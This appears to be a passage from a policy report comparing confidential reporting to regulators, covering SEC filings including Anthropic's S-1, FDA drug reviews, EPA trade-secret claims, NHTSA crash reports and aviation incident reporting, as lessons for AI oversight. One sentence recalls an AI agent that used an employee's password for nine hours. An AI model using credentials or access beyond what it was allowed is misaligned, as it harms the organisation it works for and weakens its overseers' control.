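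Fund managers feared that Form PF would let rivals learn what they owned. If a fund has to sell a large holding, traders who know about it can sell first and push the price down. In August 2011, two months before the SEC adopted the form, Senator Bernie Sanders released another regulator's confidential data on individual traders' oil positions in 2008. The Form PF statute lets Congress see the answers but requires it to keep them confidential. Hackers entered the SEC's EDGAR filing system in 2016, but funds file Form PF through a different system. No large leak of Form PF answers seems to have become public.

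Little is known about whether the answers are accurate, because the SEC has published no overall error rate and outsiders cannot check the forms. In 2018 the SEC fined 13 managers $75,000 each for repeatedly failing to file. Missing forms are fairly easy to notice because managers also list their funds on a public form, but a false figure for a fund's borrowing would be much harder to find.

Even an accurate form can leave officials uncertain about risk. In 2015, Mark Flood, Phillip Monin and Lina Bandyopadhyay of the Treasury's Office of Financial Research generated artificial funds that would have given similar answers on Form PF, and found that the funds could differ widely in how much they risked losing. The form's broad categories caused the problem, so stronger secrecy or greater honesty would not have solved it. An AI model's score on a hacking test leaves similar uncertainty if it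 is reported without the testing method.

Form PF gives officials information that voluntary sources miss. In a 2020 paper, Daniel Barth and colleagues combined Form PF data with commercial databases and found that the hedge fund industry was much larger than earlier estimates had suggested, partly because many funds did not report to the databases. This is good evidence for compulsory reporting, but it does not show how much confidentiality contributed, because every fund had to file under the same confidentiality rules.

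The SEC has since tried to get faster reports. Since December 2023, managers of large hedge funds have had to report certain emergencies, such as extraordinary investment losses, within 72 hours. The SEC had first proposed one business day. In 2024 it adopted a longer version of the form, but postponed it several times.

### What Anthropic told investors

Securities law now covers some of Anthropic's commercial information because the company plans to sell shares. Anthropic gave the SEC a confidential draft of its registration statement on June 1, 2026, and published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26, so officials had the document almost five months before competitors did. Companies that use this process must eventually publish their confidential drafts too, and the SEC later releases its staff's comments. Researchers will then be able to check what Anthropic added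 or corrected after officials questioned it, which they cannot do with the confidential summaries it sends to California.

The published material contains details that a rival would want. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes terms in the attached contracts that let Google tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (Huxiu, 2026) reports computing agreements worth about $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft. The Commerce Department had promised to keep developers' plans for computing clusters secret under the 2023 executive order. Anthropic disclosed the size of its agreements because it was seeking money from public investors, who need to know what it has promised to spend.

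In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic also stated that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Five days earlier, METR had published its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration.

Securities law gave Anthropic a strong reason to be careful. If a developer sold $20 billion of shares and the price fell 10 percent when a serious omission came to light, buyers could claim up to about $2 billion, while California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. But METR's report or Anthropic's own review could just as well have prompted the statement, and the sequence of events cannot show which did.

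In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing as saying that Anthropic's business would lose to its rivals unless its models learned to improve their successors. Mowshowitz also thinks the company played down the danger to sound like a normal business, mentioning threats to human survival only briefly. Huxiu counted nine risk factors about safety, six of them about the technology itself, including weapons development, cyberattacks and models acting on their own. Both descriptions can be right, because a company can protect itself from lawsuits by listing a risk in terms too general to show readers how likely it is.

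### What investors do not need to know

Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, propose building AI oversight on this system. They want the SEC to explain which AI matters are material, require companies to report each year on how they manage AI, and add AI incidents to Form 8-K, which companies use to announce important events between regular reports. Their model is a 2023 rule on cyberattacks. A company that decides an attack is material has four business days to report it, but it can leave out technical details that would hinder its response.

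Researchers collected 7,856 AI-related announcements that 1,741 companies made on Form 8-K between November 2022 and September 2025. The announcements mostly concerned deals and financial results, and rarely mentioned safety. An AI model classified about two-thirds of them as positive, but this is a rough measure because even a routine contract notice can sound positive. The large technology companies made few of the announcements. Microsoft, for example, made 10.

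When Strauss and colleagues wrote, Anthropic and OpenAI were both private, so most of these rules did not apply to them. Strauss and colleagues wanted Congress to make it harder for large companies to stay private. Anthropic's listing would make it subject to the rules without a new law, but most of them would still not apply to OpenAI while it stayed private.

Their proposal would cover business failures well. If a bank's model set the wrong interest rate on thousands of loans, the bank would have to tell investors. But Strauss and colleagues deliberately base the reporting requirement on a model's effect on the business rather than on what the model can do. If a model had just learned to break into power companies' networks, no report would have to mention it until that ability affected the reporting company's operations, customers or profits.

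The agent that used an employee's password for nine hours would probably not qualify either, since a company with billions in revenue could fix the problem without investors noticing the cost. Regulators would still want to warn other developers about it.

Investors also have less at stake than the public. Courts decide whether a possible event is material by weighing its probability against its magnitude. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance this year of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion. If the developer is worth $1 trillion, its shareholders can lose at most that much, so their expected loss is $100 million, or 0.01 percent of the company's value, which a reasonable investor might ignore. The studies of companies that broke environmental laws also suggest that investors pay limited attention to harm that falls on others.

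Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. That duty governs how they run the company, but the SEC still judges its filings by what matters to a reasonable investor.

Even if the SEC changed that test, Form 8-K would be unsuitable for some of the information a safety regulator needs, such as the method behind a hacking score, because everything on the form is public.

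## What does drug regulation show about confidential reporting to a regulator?

Drug companies routinely give a regulator information that they would never put in a securities filing. A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of its trials, including the failures, and explain how it makes the drug. In return, the agency promises to keep this information secret, and an official who reveals a secret manufacturing process can go to prison for up to a year. Under its regulations, the FDA does not even confirm that it has an application for an unapproved drug unless the company has already made this public.

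Companies cannot sell a new drug without the FDA's approval. Congress first required them to apply in 1938, and since 1962 they have had to prove that a drug is effective as well as safe.

### What an omission costs

Suppose a drug company has a secret manufacturing process that is as valuable, and as likely to leak, as the AI developer's training method in the earlier example, so full reporting has the same expected cost of $5 million. The company expects to earn $1 billion a year from the drug until its patent expires. If it leaves the process out of its application, there is a 10 percent chance that the FDA notices and sends the application back, which delays sales by six months and costs about $500 million. The expected cost of the omission is therefore $50 million, ten times the cost of full reporting. The AI developer, which faced only a fine, expected to lose $100,000 by leaving out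 its training method.

These figures are invented, but the difference in scale is realistic. It may explain why companies have kept applying for approval even though regulators have failed to protect company secrets. An FDA chemist traded shares on such secrets, and hackers stole others from the EU's drug regulator, the EMA, in 2020.

Drug companies still submit applications with serious gaps, and the FDA can refuse to review those that are too weak. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) examined 644 reasons for 103 such refusals. About 84 percent of the reasons concerned scientific deficiencies, mostly in the evidence on safety and effectiveness or in the quality of the product. The refusals are not evidence that companies were hiding information, because they may have run too few trials or run them badly. But the FDA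 can use the refusals to count how often applications fall short, and no AI regulator has published a similar count.

### How the FDA checks what it receives

A company must send the FDA its plan for a trial before enrolling patients, so it cannot later hide the trial or switch to a more favorable measure of success. After the trial, it submits data on individual patients, and the agency's statisticians rerun the analysis. Inspectors visit factories, and at some of the clinics that took part they compare the submitted data with patients' medical records.

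These checks can also expose a report that is true but useless. Some companies recorded suicidal thoughts and behavior in antidepressant trials under headings such as "emotional lability", according to *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials*. In 2002 FDA reviewers noticed that heading in trials of paroxetine (Paxil) in children and asked the manufacturer to explain it. They would have had little reason to ask without the patients' records. The company's fuller analysis in 2003 showed more suicidal behavior among children on the drug than on a placebo.

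Some people who submit false data are prosecuted. Anne Kirkman-Campbell, an Alabama doctor who had enrolled about 400 people in a study of the antibiotic Ketek, pleaded guilty to fraud in 2003 and was sentenced to nearly five years in prison for faking data. But the FDA had shown the study to a panel of outside advisers that January. It kept its doubts about the data secret because a criminal investigation was under way, and this misled the panel.

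Detection can also be slow. In 2005 a former employee, Dinesh Thakur, told the FDA that the generic drugmaker Ranbaxy had faked data. In 2013 the company pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $500 million. In March 2019 a Novartis subsidiary learned that somebody had manipulated data from mouse tests of its gene therapy Zolgensma, but it didn't tell the FDA until late June, a month after the agency had approved the drug. The FDA kept the drug on the market because the evidence from patients still supported it. Even a company that needs approval may report bad news late, and a pending approval is one reason to wait.

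### What the public did not learn

For decades, doctors learned about new drugs mainly from medical journals, which received a very different account from the one in the FDA's files. Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had once reviewed drugs for the FDA, and several colleagues measured the difference in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008). They took the agency's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, and searched the literature for matching articles.

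| FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Of the 51 trials published in journals, 48 (94 percent) appeared to show that the drug worked. The FDA judged that only 51 percent of all the trials it reviewed did. The published articles also exaggerated how well the drugs worked, by 32 percent overall and by between 11 and 69 percent for individual drugs. If patients' scores on a depression questionnaire typically vary by about eight points, the average drug beat the placebo by about 2.5 points in the FDA's files and 3.3 points in the journals.

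The study could not show whether companies had failed to submit the missing articles or journals had rejected them. Antidepressants may also be an extreme case. *Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials* found that only four of 24 trials were unpublished, and that the link between a trial's result and its publication was not statistically significant. But *Reporting Bias in Drug Trials Submitted to the Food and Drug Administration* (Rising, Bacchetti and Bero, 2008) looked at every new type of drug approved in 2001 and 2002 and found the same tendency as in the antidepressant trials. Nine conclusions had changed between the FDA's review and the journal article, all in the drug's favor.

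The antidepressant files are weak evidence that secrecy made companies more candid, although they gave the FDA a full account in confidence and the public a flattering one. The FDA received the failed trials because it already knew about them and could refuse approval without them. It also released its reviews of approved drugs, which made Turner's study possible, so a company that filed a full application in the 1990s could expect outsiders to eventually read at least part of the FDA's assessment.

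The released files also had gaps. For *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits* (2008), researchers used a FOIA request to get the FDA's reviews of six antidepressants. The reviews left out the average improvement in nine trials where the drug had not clearly beaten the placebo. The researchers recovered four of the nine averages from a register that the manufacturer GlaxoSmithKline kept on its website.

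The FDA's inspection findings also mostly stayed in its files. In 2015, Charles Seife, a journalism professor, reported that he had identified 57 published trials in which FDA inspectors had found serious violations, including false information in 22 of them. Only three of the 78 articles on these trials mentioned the problems.

### What companies said about rejections

When the FDA turns down a drug, it sends the company a "complete response letter" that lists the problems it found. The agency traditionally kept these letters secret unless it later approved the drug, so investors and patients had to rely on the company's announcement. FDA researchers compared the letters with the announcements in *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (Lurie et al., 2015). They took all 61 applications that first received such a letter between August 2008 and June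 2013, split the letters into 687 statements, and looked for each one in the company's press release.

Companies' press releases included only 93 of the statements in the FDA rejection letters studied, or 14 percent. For 11 letters the company issued no press release, and in another 13 cases the press release matched nothing in the letter. Companies were most willing to report requests for a new trial, mentioning 19 of 32. Clinical Research News' *The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA* (2015) suggests this is because such a request makes it sound as if the drug has a clear path to approval. Seven letters reported that more patients had died on the drug than in the comparison group, but only one press release mentioned this.

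In the 14 percent figure, a minor manufacturing query counts the same as a finding that the drug does not work, and a company has no general duty to repeat every query in a press release. Leaving out the deaths is harder to excuse. Chahal and colleagues found that companies disclosed even less about refusals to start a review, announcing 16 of the 103 letters and giving 35 of the 644 reasons.

The FDA therefore knew much more than the public, which is what a confidential system is meant to achieve. A rejected drug cannot reach pharmacies, so most patients were safe without this information, but people considering a trial of the same drug would have wanted to know about the deaths. The EMA, by contrast, must publish its reasons when it refuses a drug. Health Canada publishes little. In 11 cases between late 2015 and 2022, companies withdrew applications after the agency had found deficiencies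 that would have ruled out approval, and it generally gave few details or none, according to *New drug submissions in Canada*.

### Opening the files

Journal editors and Congress tried to stop companies from hiding trials. In 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials that sponsors had publicly registered before starting them. A 2007 US law made registration compulsory for many trials and required companies to post the results.

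In a follow-up, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants, approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals reported 47 percent of the negative trials accurately, up from 11 percent, and exaggerated the drugs' effect about half as much as before. Five of the six unpublished trials concerned one drug, and there was no reporting bias for the two drugs approved in 2013. But there were only 15 negative trials, and there were also lawsuits over hidden results and bad publicity during this period, so Turner and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement the new rules had caused. Officials had barely enforced the 2007 law, and had left more than $5 billion in fines uncollected.

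In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin found a sharper change in the results of large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Of 30 trials published before 2000, when registration became standard, 17 showed a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later. Better ordinary treatment may have made the benefits of new treatments harder to detect, but researchers who have to name their measure of success in advance also have fewer ways to find a favorable result.

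Europe went further by releasing companies' own trial reports. After the European Ombudsman criticized the EMA in 2010 for refusing to give them to researchers, the agency began releasing them on request. In 2014 it adopted a policy of publishing them on its website without waiting for a request, for applications filed from 2015 on. Companies can propose redactions but must justify each one. In the first year of publication, the EMA posted about 1.3 million pages. It rejected most of the commercial redactions companies proposed, and those it accepted affected about 0.01 percent of the pages. That figure excludes manufacturing methods, which the policy does not cover. The rejections suggest that companies overclaim when they can, and that most of their claims fail when they have to justify them. The EMA suspended the policy for most drugs in 2018, when Brexit forced it to move from London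 to Amsterdam, and restarted it in 2023.

Two companies fought these releases in court. PTC Therapeutics objected when the EMA decided to give another company the main trial report on Translarna, its treatment for a muscle-wasting disease. MSD Animal Health objected to the release of safety studies on Bravecto, a flea and tick treatment for dogs. Both argued that the law should presume such reports to be confidential as a whole. One of the EU court's legal advisers agreed, but in January 2020 the Court of Justice ruled for the EMA. It held that a company must identify the passages it wants to protect and explain how releasing each one would harm it. A hypothetical risk of misuse is not enough. The EMA had already blacked out parts of PTC's report, including references to its discussions with the FDA about the trial's design.

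### The FDA's rejection letters

In 2010, an FDA task force proposed publishing rejection letters, but the agency did not act. Scott Gottlieb, who later ran the agency, said the obstacle was the staffing needed to redact the letters, never industry's objections, according to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*. In July 2025, the FDA released more than 200 letters. *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy?* (Wicks and Butler, 2025) pointed out that most were already public because they concerned drugs the agency had since approved. The larger change came that September, when the FDA posted 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to release future letters promptly.

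In April 2026 the law firm Covington & Burling petitioned the FDA on behalf of an unnamed drug company to stop publishing letters about unapproved drugs, or at least to warn companies first and let them object. Dickos and Butler (2026) report in *CRL Release Update* that, according to the firm, at least 36 of 127 such letters revealed an application that the drug's maker had never made public, a disclosure that FDA rules forbid. Four contained detailed clinical information that the firm considered highly competitively sensitive.

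The FDA stopped releasing letters that month. It confirmed the pause in July and posted 14 more letters days later, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters* (2026). PharmaVoice reported that redactions made whole sections of some of the new letters unreadable. In October the agency defended its policy of releasing letters in *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026), which cites the 2015 study of press releases. But by November 12 it seemed to have paused the releases again, according to Liu's *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (2026).

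A company that sends the FDA a full application cannot know which of these policies will be in force when the agency replies. Monsanto, by contrast, knew the terms when it filed after 1978.

### Did companies tell the regulator less?

Nobody seems to have measured whether companies put less information in drug applications as regulators opened the files to the public. It seems doubtful that they did, because the required contents did not shrink and regulators could still refuse an application. Companies have instead changed how they write. A 2016 manual for writers of trial reports advises them to prepare the text with publication in mind, so that it needs less redaction.

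The effect is more likely to appear where the law does not specify what a company must tell the regulator, such as in early discussions about trial design. Mondaq's *Transparency So Radical It Overlooks Law and Tradition* warns that companies must now assume that what they tell the FDA could become public through a rejection letter. RAPS's *Expert: FDA's real-time release of CRLs may violate law, hinder discussion with sponsors* reports a similar warning from Eva Temkin, an industry lawyer. Both warnings are predictions by lawyers for drug companies about a policy barely a year old, and they concern the part of the relationship between companies and the FDA that outsiders are least able to observe.

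Publication has probably changed what companies tell the public. Debevoise's *FDA's Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters ("CRLs")* (2026) warns clients that investors can now compare their statements with the FDA's letters, which the agency gave as one of its aims. When the FDA rejected a drug from Disc Medicine in February 2026, the company published the letter itself, according to BioSpace's *FDA's CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*. Capricor complained that the FDA had given it no notice and had misinterpreted its data. Researchers could repeat the 2015 study on announcements since September 2025 to see whether the share of matching statements has risen from 14 percent. The pauses in publication would make a cleaner comparison difficult, because a company rejected in May 2026 could guess that its letter might still be published.

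Companies learn from their competitors' failures. Joshua Krieger found in a 2021 study that when a drug project failed, companies with a project aimed at the same disease through the same biological mechanism became more than twice as likely to abandon theirs. Those that did saved money, and fewer patients took part in trials that had no hope of success. The company whose project failed gained nothing from sharing the result, though it may have lost little, since the project had already ended.

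Covington's client called publishing the FDA's letters freeriding. The FDA had said that publication would help companies "avoid blind alleys and common missteps", and the petition treats that as an admission that the agency is helping competitors find shortcuts. The objection is strongest when the drug is still in development. A company that has spent two years discovering that its trial measured the wrong outcome may want to run a better one, and a rival who reads the letter can start with the better design.

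Cyrus Aghamolla and Richard Thakor (2022) found that private drug companies became significantly more likely to go public after the 2007 law forced them to reveal information about their trials. A private company can normally keep its research secret, and once it loses that advantage, it gives up less by going public. This is good evidence that companies value secrecy enough to change a major decision over it, although it doesn't show whether they were less candid with the FDA.

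### Why AI developers have more to lose

A drug company whose trial report becomes public still has legal protection against copying. It usually holds a patent on the drug, which bars rivals from selling it even if they have read the report. In the United States, generic makers generally cannot rely on the original company's trials for five years after a new chemical drug is approved, and the FDA cannot approve a copy of a biological drug for 12 years. At the time of the 2020 rulings, EU law barred rivals from using a company's data in their own applications for eight years.

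AI developers have no comparable protection. They could patent some training methods, but a patent publishes the method, and a rival using it inside its own data center would be hard to catch. No law gives developers a fixed number of years during which competitors can't use their disclosed tests or recipes. Congress could pass one, but it would be hard to enforce. Drug regulators enforce exclusivity by refusing to accept or approve the copy, whereas AI models don't need any American agency's approval before release.

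The comparison also depends on the kind of secret. A rival can learn from a drug company's trial results whether the drug works but not how to make it, and the FDA and the EMA still keep manufacturing methods secret. An AI developer's test scores resemble trial results, and its training recipe resembles a manufacturing method. The improved hacking test from the earlier example fits neither category, because it measures the model, as a trial measures a drug, but would also help a rival improve its own products. Publishing the design of a depression trial carries far less risk.

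Drug regulators also have agreed measures of success. Each trial plan specifies the outcome that counts, and an independent statistician can work out whether the drug passed. Turner and colleagues (2022) describe two trials of the antidepressant desvenlafaxine, run by its maker, that the FDA judged negative. The published article combined them, used a different method of accounting for patients who had dropped out, and reported a significant benefit. The FDA could discount this result because the original trial plans specified the method. AI has few agreed tests, so officials usually have no such standard to check a developer's score against.

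A drug company has to run trials to get approval, while California lets AI developers largely choose what to test. If the FDA worked that way, the maker of an antidepressant could skip a trial it expected to fail and still file an honest report.

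## What happened when chemical makers, carmakers and infrastructure operators had to report?

The FDA can keep a product off the market until its maker has answered the agency's questions, but few other regulators can. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires a company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it makes a new chemical, but until 2016 the company could start production after 90 days unless the agency stepped in. Carmakers need no federal approval to sell a car with a new driving system, and a power company is already running when hackers break in. AI developers are in a similar position, so these industries may be a better guide than the drug industry to how AI developers will report.

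### Secrecy for the asking

The Toxic Substances Control Act let companies mark almost anything they filed as confidential, often by ticking a box. EPA then had to keep the information secret unless it challenged the claim and won. GAO reported in 2005 that about 95 percent of notices about new chemicals contained something the company called confidential. EPA challenged about 14 claims a year, and companies withdrew nearly all of them.

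EPA picked the claims that looked wrong, so this does not mean nearly every claim was unjustified. It concentrated on health and safety studies, which the law mostly does not let companies keep secret. Denison, then a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, describes a slightly broader test in *Worse than we thought*, summarizing a 1992 study that consultants wrote for EPA. In a pilot program that began in 1990, the agency challenged every confidentiality claim in a batch of health and safety filings, and every company withdrew or narrowed its claim.

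One of those companies had hidden its name and the name of a chemical that might pose a substantial risk. When EPA asked why, the company said that the health effect was "highly unusual" and that it wanted to avoid unnecessary concern until it had done more research. It was protecting its reputation, and the filing would not have given rivals a recipe.

The consultants also found that claims became more common when they became easier to make. Until 1982, EPA required substantiation, meaning a company had to justify a claim about a new chemical when it filed. About 70 percent of notices in the first four years kept the chemical's identity secret. After EPA dropped the requirement, the share rose to 92 percent by 1990. Claims also spread in reports of substantial risk, from 15–18 percent in the mid-1980s to 48 percent in 1990. The requirement had never applied to those reports, so its removal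 cannot explain that increase, but companies may have noticed that nobody checked their claims.

Companies claimed trade secrecy far less often under a different law, which requires factories to report the toxic chemicals they release to a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory. In 1988 they filed more than 70,000 forms and made 23 trade-secret claims. A company had to justify each claim when it filed, a senior official had to certify it, and a false claim could bring penalties. The comparison exaggerates the effect of those rules, because the inventory covers a list of well-known chemicals, while the identity of a new chemical may be the whole invention.

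Excessive confidentiality claims kept information from state officials as well as the public, since, as GAO noted, EPA generally could not share confidential data with states. When chemical companies and EPA cooperated in a study that gave Illinois access to such data, state officials identified highly toxic substances that belonged in their emergency plans. They also found companies that had reported information to EPA but had not reported it to the state as required.

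### Did secrecy buy fuller reports?

Confidentiality alone did not get EPA good reports from chemical makers. About 85 percent of notices about new chemicals contained no health data, according to Denison. The main reason was that the law did not require companies to test a chemical before filing.

Some companies also held back results they did have. In 1991 EPA offered reduced penalties, capped at $1 million per company, to companies that handed over old studies they should already have reported. It received more than 10,000 studies. The confidentiality protections had not changed, which suggests that many companies had feared punishment more than disclosure, or had never looked through their files until the offer gave them a reason to.

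DuPont learned in 1981 that PFOA, a chemical it used to make Teflon, could pass from a pregnant worker to her fetus. It did not tell EPA, which got the information two decades later from a lawyer who was suing DuPont. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $10.25 million in penalties and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. Concern about competitors is a poor explanation for DuPont's silence, since the finding would not have helped anyone make Teflon. EPA would have learned that the chemical might be dangerous even from a confidential report.

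### What EPA found when it checked

Congress rewrote the rules in 2016, and companies must now justify most confidentiality claims when they file them. EPA must review claims about the identity of chemicals already on the market, and at least a quarter of most other claims, within 90 days. Most protection expires after ten years unless the company renews it. EPA can also share confidential data with states that agree to protect it. EPA (2023) issued detailed rules for making and reviewing claims.

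EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* gives results up to April 2025, and National Law Review's *EPA Publishes TSCA CBI Review Statistics* gives early results. Subtracting EPA's October 2024 totals from its April 2025 totals shows only the most recent decisions.

| EPA's decision | Early decisions | All decisions to April 2025 | October 2024 to April 2025 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every claim reviewed | 523 (91%) | 6,483 (61%) | 150 (32%) |
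| Denied every claim reviewed | 5 (1%) | 3,042 (28%) | 196 (42%) |
| Approved some, denied others | 34 (6%) | 1,168 (11%) | 118 (25%) |
| Denied at least one, appeal still possible | 10 (2%) | – | – |
| Total | 572 | 10,693 | 464 |

EPA has rejected at least part of a company's confidentiality claims in about four of every ten decided cases, even though companies knew that someone might check. The approval rate seems to have fallen steeply, but EPA changed how it counts cases in 2021 and may have been deciding different kinds of claims in different periods. Some companies probably lost because they filled in the forms badly, so a denial means that a claim was unsupported, not necessarily that it was dishonest.

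Nobody can say whether the reform made overclaiming less common, because EPA never reviewed a representative sample of claims before 2016. The reviews are also slow. In October 2024, EPA had 7,121 cases waiting, despite the 90-day limit.

The first confidentiality claims under the new system reached their ten-year limit on June 22, 2026. EPA publishes lists of claims about to expire but identifies them by case number, so companies have to match the numbers with their own records, according to National Law Review. The number of renewals will help show how many of these secrets companies still value, although some claims may lapse because companies forgot about them. Chemical companies told GAO in 2005 that some information stops needing protection after a while.

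### Three fields that carmakers can hide

A 2021 order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires named companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving. The order covers driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a human stays alert, and automated driving systems, such as those in Waymo's robotaxis, which do all the driving. A company must report a serious crash if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact.

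NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) lets companies claim confidentiality for only three fields: the version of the automation, whether the car was operating in the conditions its designers intended, and the crash narrative. NHTSA tells companies in advance that it will publish the rest, apart from personal details. It cites *Argus Leader*, the Supreme Court case about food-stamp sales, to show that it has given them no assurance of privacy for those fields.

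Companies used the same option in opposite ways. The figures below come from *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* and *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*, two articles by Electrek, a trade outlet that often criticizes Tesla. "FSD" is Full Self-Driving, Tesla's name for a driver-assistance system.

| System | Company | Crash narratives withheld |
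|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance | Tesla | 99.9 percent |
| Driver assistance | GM, Ford, Honda, Toyota | Almost none |
| Automated driving | Tesla | All, until May 2026 |
| Automated driving | Waymo, Zoox, May Mobility and others | None withheld in full |

Tesla has argued that rivals could use its self-driving crash data to judge how well each version of its software works, according to Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public*. This is a real commercial concern, but a rival would also need to know how many miles each version had driven, which companies do not report. Waymo competes in the same business but publishes its crash narratives.

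Because of the missing fields, researchers could not tell whether a Tesla had hit another car or been hit by it, or whether a software update had worked. If ten cars ran into parked trucks in the spring and two did in the fall, for example, researchers would need the software versions to know whether those two had received the fix.

### What the narratives turned out to contain

Tesla removed the redactions from all 17 of its robotaxi crash narratives in May 2026. In six of the crashes, another road user hit a stationary Tesla. In another six, the Tesla touched an object such as a chain, a pole or a trailer hitch while driving itself. In two, a remote operator took control and drove into a fence and a construction barricade. The other three involved a dog, a car that reversed into the Tesla and an SUV that hit it from behind as it crept forward.

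The narratives contain no design details that a competitor could obviously copy. They show that remote operators had crashed the cars, which Tesla may have preferred to keep quiet, but also that the company was not to blame in many cases. Electrek, which had criticized the secrecy, concluded that Tesla had damaged its own reputation by hiding that context.

Tesla's redactions may have been justified, however. The Washington Post had sued for similar records, and in April 2026 a federal judge accepted that Tesla's version data and crash narratives were confidential because their release would cause competitive harm. *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the judge did not accept this for the field on operating conditions, because NHTSA had not shown that releasing it would cause harm. A month later Tesla published the robotaxi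 narratives anyway but kept redacting those about driver assistance.

Outsiders have worked around some of those redactions by using the fields Tesla cannot redact, which include the city, the month, the vehicle, the time of day and often the speed. Electrek converts the time to the local zone, looks for a matching crash in the local news and checks that no other crash that month fits. By mid-October 2026 it had matched nine fatal crashes that the press had covered without mentioning driver assistance. In one, a car left the road in Clute, Texas, and the police suspected a medical emergency. Tesla's report showed that driver assistance was on and the car was traveling at 104 miles an hour.

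Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, report that the investigation found three more such fatal crashes in November. A match shows that the system was on within 30 seconds of the crash, but not that it caused the crash. The method works only for crashes that a local news outlet covered.

### Late reports, with and without secrecy

NHTSA's staff can read the fields Tesla redacts, so the redactions should not have hindered them. But the protection does not seem to have made Tesla more forthcoming. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) opened an audit of more than 100 Tesla reports that had arrived several months or more after the crashes. NHTSA also asked about crashes that customers had allegedly described to Tesla and that Tesla had never reported.

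In one case, a fatal crash happened on November 28, 2023, but NHTSA did not receive the report until June 27, 2024. The next day, Tesla began work on an update to the software that detects when the car's cameras cannot see well. The reporting deadline runs from the day a company learns of a crash, so the delay does not prove that Tesla broke the rules. Faulty communication equipment in some cars may also have delayed reports.

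Ford, which redacts almost nothing, was late too. It learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks later, and of another in Philadelphia when federal investigators called a month later. Consumer Reports (2026), citing the investigators, says Ford was collecting data from its cars to evaluate the driving system but had not set up the program to send crash information. Consumer Reports wants any company that can monitor its cars to be required to look for crashes in the data.

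This makes it risky to compare companies by their report counts. Suppose company A's cars drive a billion miles with driver assistance on and have 400 crashes, all of which A learns about. Company B's cars drive 100 million miles and have 80 crashes, but B learns of only 40. A looks ten times as dangerous by report counts. Dividing by miles makes the two look equal, at 0.4 reported crashes per million miles, even though B's cars crash twice as often. Tesla files about 85 percent of all driver-assistance reports, and NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company with better data links may report more crashes for that reason alone. NHTSA also does not collect the mileage needed to calculate crash rates.

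Tesla has used its own statistics to advertise its software as far safer than human drivers. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), two senators pointed out that Tesla counts a crash against the system only if the system was on within five seconds of impact, while NHTSA uses a 30-second window. They also asked why NHTSA allows the redactions, since its chief counsel can reject confidentiality claims.

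The 2025 version of the order did not change the three fields. It extended the deadline for reporting the worst crashes from one day to five, stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash, and stopped requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes whose only serious result was a towed car. Totals from before and after June 2025 are therefore not comparable. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, Consumer Reports welcomed the decision to keep the order but complained that the new version did little about underreporting.

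In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA declined to add mileage or independent verification to its crash-reporting order. It argued that the reports are an early warning, that verifying them first would delay them, and that it compares them with police reports, news stories and complaints. It can also request more data. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) accompanied the extra data that NHTSA had requested about eight crashes. NHTSA now plans to make the order a permanent regulation.

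### Pilots who report their own mistakes

Confidentiality has a much better reputation in aviation, where people who report incidents also get limited protection from punishment. In December 1974, a TWA jet approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a hill in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood similar approach instructions and narrowly missed the same hill. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

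The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program in 1975, but pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its staff remove the names before adding a report to the public database, and NASA says it has never exposed a reporter's identity. The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone. A pilot who reports a violation within ten days can also avoid a fine or suspension for it, as long as it was unintentional, involved no crime or accident, and was the pilot's first in five years.

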